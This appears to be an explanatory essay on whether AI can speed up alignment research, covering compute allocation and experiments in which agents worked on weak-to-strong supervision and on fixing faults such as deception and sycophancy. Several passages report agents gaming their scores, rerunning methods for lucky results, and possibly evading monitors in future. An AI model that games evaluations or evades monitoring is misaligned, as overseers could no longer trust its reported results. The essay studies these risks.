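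Carlsmith also points out that AI that cheats or flatters its users hampers capabilities researchers too, so companies have a commercial reason to fix these faults. But a mistake in a safety assessment could cause a catastrophe, while a company that makes a mistake in capabilities research may lose a training run and try again. The fixes could also come too late if companies concentrate on automating AI research first and leave fields such as biology until later.

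In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research wants people to start building automated systems now. Hobbhahn distinguishes automating a procedure that humans have designed from automating research itself, and thinks much of the first kind is already possible. For example, before a new model arrives, a team could prepare tests of whether it hides its abilities or would collude with another AI. If the model passed, the team would immediately use it to attack other models and find their weaknesses, while a trusted AI monitored it. Hobbhahn guesses that capabilities teams already have similar systems, for instance to turn each new model into a smaller and cheaper one.

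Like Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, Hobbhahn thinks that even a temporary lead would justify this preparation. The preparation would probably help most with tests for dangerous capabilities and with AI control, which already have the highest scores among Wehner's safety areas. Hobbhahn concedes that many projects in scalable oversight and any entirely new approach to interpretability would be harder to automate than a typical capabilities project.

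Like Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, Wehner recommends data, scaffolding, computing power and wider adoption. Wehner also suggests that a company could reserve each new model for safety research for the first month. The most important remedy in Wehner's model is to turn more safety problems into ones that can be scored. This alone would close the gap only if safety research's average feedback rating rose from 3.4 to about 7.7, slightly above the rating for capabilities research. That seems out of reach if Griffin is right, although a smaller rise could help alongside other measures.

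### A larger share of computing power

Giving safety research more computing power could make up for a smaller speed-up from AI. Suppose a company gives 10% of its research computing power to safety and 90% to capabilities, and the effort in each equals its share multiplied by the speed-up from AI. Before AI helps, the ratio of safety effort to capabilities effort is 1 to 9. If AI then multiplies safety work by 3 and capabilities work by 5, the efforts become 0.3 and 4.5, a ratio of 1 to 15.

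To restore the 1-to-9 ratio of safety to capabilities effort, the company has to raise safety research's share of its chips to about 16%. Safety effort is then about 0.47 and capabilities effort about 4.2, only 6% less than before the reallocation. If the gap were wider, with AI multiplying capabilities work by 10 and safety work by 2, safety research would need about 36% of the chips.

As Griffin points out, people need to solve alignment for a given level of ability before AI reaches that level, and they could also fail to do so at the original ratio of 1 to 9. Both kinds of research would also move several times faster than before, leaving less time for everything else.

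More chips don't solve the problem of undetected errors either. In the example of the ten papers, a company could pay for a hundred more based on the same theory, and the chance of scheming would still be about 10%. If a good test of the theory cut the chance that it was wrong from 20% to 5%, the chance of scheming would fall below 3%. But people would have to recognise that the theory needed testing and interpret the result correctly, and those are fuzzy tasks too.

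## What experiments with automated alignment research have shown

By early 2026, AI agents could do much of the engineering in a machine-learning experiment, such as implementing a method from a paper or running a standard set of tests. Two Anthropic experiments that year examined whether agents could also do alignment research by proposing ideas, testing them and using the results to decide what to try next. In both, people chose the problem and defined the score beforehand, so the agents mostly avoided the fuzzy judgements in which Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to go unnoticed.

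### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

People may one day have to train AI whose work they can't fully judge. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model stands in for the humans. The weak model labels examples, with some mistakes, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The aim is for the strong model to learn the task without copying the mistakes.

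Researchers score a method by the share of the performance gap it recovers. Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model would get 80% right if it trained on correct labels, a gap of 20 points. If the strong model gets 65% after training on the weak teacher's labels, it has recovered 5 of those points, for a score of 0.25. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct labels.

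In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried to raise this score on the task of predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. They used small models that they could train in under two hours. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

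The agents shared a forum for their findings and could submit any attempt to a server for a score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that each agent also got a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score. Making the agents follow a fixed sequence of steps also hurt results, because agents that planned for themselves ran tests that needed little compute before starting a full training run.

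One of their methods, which scored 0.78, estimated how likely the weak teacher was to be wrong about each example. It combined this estimate with the strong model's own guess to correct the labels, then trained the strong model on them. Wen and colleagues could still understand such methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have.

The comparison with humans is uneven. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in about 112 hours, while the agents put in 800. The people were also tuning known methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones. Because the agents could submit unlimited attempts to the same test, they could pick methods that happened to suit it. Some agents gamed the score in ways the researchers had not predicted, but the researchers caught and disqualified those entries.

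Tests on other tasks give a better idea of what the agents had found. The researchers applied two of the methods to judging whether maths answers and pieces of code were correct. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, still double the human result. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made the model worse at code, because it relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were poor for code.

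The researchers also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. The model's score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. The method needed a model that already had fairly clear preferences between replies before training, and Sonnet 4's preferences on this data were too weak. Wen and colleagues tried only one simple way of measuring those preferences, so a better attempt might work. For now, the result suggests that agents working on small models may find tricks that work only on those models.

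### Fixing ten known faults

In an August 2026 experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested the agents on a wider range of problems. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* describes how agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 trained small models to correct ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and revealing private information. Another version of the report has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

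Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. For every attempt, an agent wrote a short paper describing its method before seeing any result, and a monitoring model checked the code against the paper. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five public benchmarks. The agents couldn't see the test questions or train the small model to imitate a stronger one.

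A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, which rewards improvement on every benchmark. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would score 30% (the square root of 0.9 × 0.1), compared with 50% under an ordinary average. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero overall.

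The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never worked with. Chen and colleagues then used Petri, a tool in which one model generates situations that might cause another to misbehave. The fixes helped with almost every fault in these tests too, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, their fixes didn't carry over, which is a good reason to build several tests for each fault.

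The comparison with humans was again uneven. Chen and colleagues gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas, but the researchers couldn't see results and revise. The agents' best method came from about 150 scored attempts, so it probably benefited from some luck. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the human proposals. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The agents' clearest advantage was cost, since running the model cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

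Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference in a comparison of 30 runs with one and 30 without. Chen and colleagues conclude that today's agents may not need experienced researchers to guide them. This conclusion applies to improving a known kind of fix, since the agents mostly refined published techniques, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same one. All the agents had also read a survey of earlier work, so a human suggestion may not have told them much that was new.

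Anthropic says that the fixes did not degrade the models' general capabilities, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the fixes worked. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each fall was within the margin of error, because the test had only 200 prompts, too few to reliably detect a drop of about 11 points. But if each fix had been equally likely to raise or lower the score, there would be only about a one in a thousand chance of scores falling in all ten independent runs.

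### Aligning a stronger model

In a test closer to what a company would need, Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version hadn't yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 sets of training examples in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, brought the early Opus 4.8 to 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

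This result is more encouraging than the attempt with Sonnet 4, but Sonnet 5 was working towards the same kind of audit that produced the final score. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The two models were also close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an Epoch index, so the result provides little evidence about supervising a much more capable successor.

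A benchmark can't reveal a fault that nobody has thought to measure. Chen and colleagues add that some faults may appear only when an agent works for days, so researchers might need many long runs to detect them reliably. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because testing each one took only half an hour of training. They warn that if tests take longer, alignment might improve more slowly than capabilities.

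The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method to try for a lucky score. None of these became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that a future agent might.

### What companies measure

The experiments show what agents can do with a problem people have prepared for them. Companies also publish estimates of how much AI contributes to their everyday research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking AI's share of research, how well people oversee the agents, and how labs allocate computing power. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's best-known estimate, that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August 2026.

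The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company's models were improving at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and credited AI with much of the acceleration. The estimate is about capabilities, so it doesn't show how much faster safety research has become. Outsiders also can't check much of METR's reasoning. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

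In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In late November, however, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Writing more code with AI evidently doesn't guarantee faster progress, though the company's own accounts differ on how much AI has helped.

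None of these figures compares how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up capabilities research. Anthropic does separate the two in its estimates of computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives safety's estimated share for the week of 13–20 July as 6%, which means all other AI research used almost 16 times as much. But this only measures what safety research receives. A company would also need to measure results to find out whether AI was widening the gap between safety and capabilities.

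### Whether safety research is ahead

The researcher Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea thinks that safety research may benefit more from AI than capabilities research does. In comments on the forum LessWrong, Cirstea argues that published results are already stronger for automated safety research, citing the weak-to-strong experiment and a project in which agents discovered better ways of attacking language models. Cirstea thinks this is because much safety research needs less computing power, so agents can make more attempts for the same money. In the August experiment, for example, each training run took half an hour.

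However, published results are a poor basis for comparing safety research with capabilities research, because a company has good reason to publish a safety method and keep a better training method secret. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. Cirstea also quotes a remark that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had, on its own, trained another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, after Luna's initial training run. If that work mainly improved Luna's abilities, it was substantial automated capabilities research, but a one-line remark gives too little detail to compare it with a full experiment.

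Cirstea's case is stronger as a reply to anyone who thinks that agents can't do useful safety research at all. Wehner ranked scalable oversight ninth out of ten areas, but the agents made rapid progress on weak-to-strong supervision, which is part of that area, once people had defined a score for part of the problem.

The experiments also support several of the approaches that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend. Good tests gave the agents something to work towards, and more computing power let them try more ideas. Scaffolding helped when it let agents share knowledge. In single runs on sycophancy, removing the forum lowered the score by about six points, and removing the literature survey lowered it by nearly nine. Scaffolding that fixed the order of work made results worse. The agents' logs include their failed attempts, which human researchers rarely publish, and Wen and colleagues suggest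 using the logs to train later agents.

### Who poses the questions

David Africa would have expected much of this success. In March 2026, before either experiment came out, *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) predicted that AI would do nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment within 6 to 12 months. Africa thought the main obstacle was turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which questions matter. For example, researchers can't test a model for deceptive alignment until they define the term precisely enough to know that the test measures the right thing.

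Africa expected AI to make this work perhaps twice as fast by suggesting possible definitions, but not to replace human judgement within 18 months, by September 2027. Africa therefore wanted funders to stop paying people to run experiments and instead back researchers who are good at choosing directions. A new way of checking claims about alignment could change the forecast by turning some of the vague questions into ones that agents can work on.

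Both Anthropic experiments fit this view, because people had already done the work that Africa considers hardest. They had decided that weak-to-strong supervision was a useful model of the real problem and chosen which benchmarks would count as evidence of honesty. Wen and colleagues themselves expect the main obstacle to shift from inventing methods to designing tests. So Cirstea could be right that agents are doing well in safety research even if Africa is right about what still limits the field.

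*Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) comes closer to testing Africa's claim because its agents had to create benchmarks. It reports that people still played a key part, especially in coming up with ideas, and that agents were not good enough at finding where a piece of research had gamed its score. This is some evidence for Africa's view, although designing a benchmark is only one part of choosing what to study.

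Agents may be getting better at smaller research decisions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test based on difficult points in real research sessions where a researcher had to choose the next step. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But someone had already chosen the research question in those sessions, and a model can get better at choosing the next step without being able to tell whether the project is worth doing.

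Anthropic hopes to use weak-to-strong supervision itself to get past this obstacle. If a method worked across many kinds of task, people could use it to train agents to judge work on fuzzy tasks, such as planning a research project, where human feedback is unreliable. Cirstea also sees this as a way to extend automation to work that is harder to evaluate. So far, the best method has recovered less than half the gap on code, where people could check the answers. On a fuzzy task, researchers may have no correct labels to calculate the score from.
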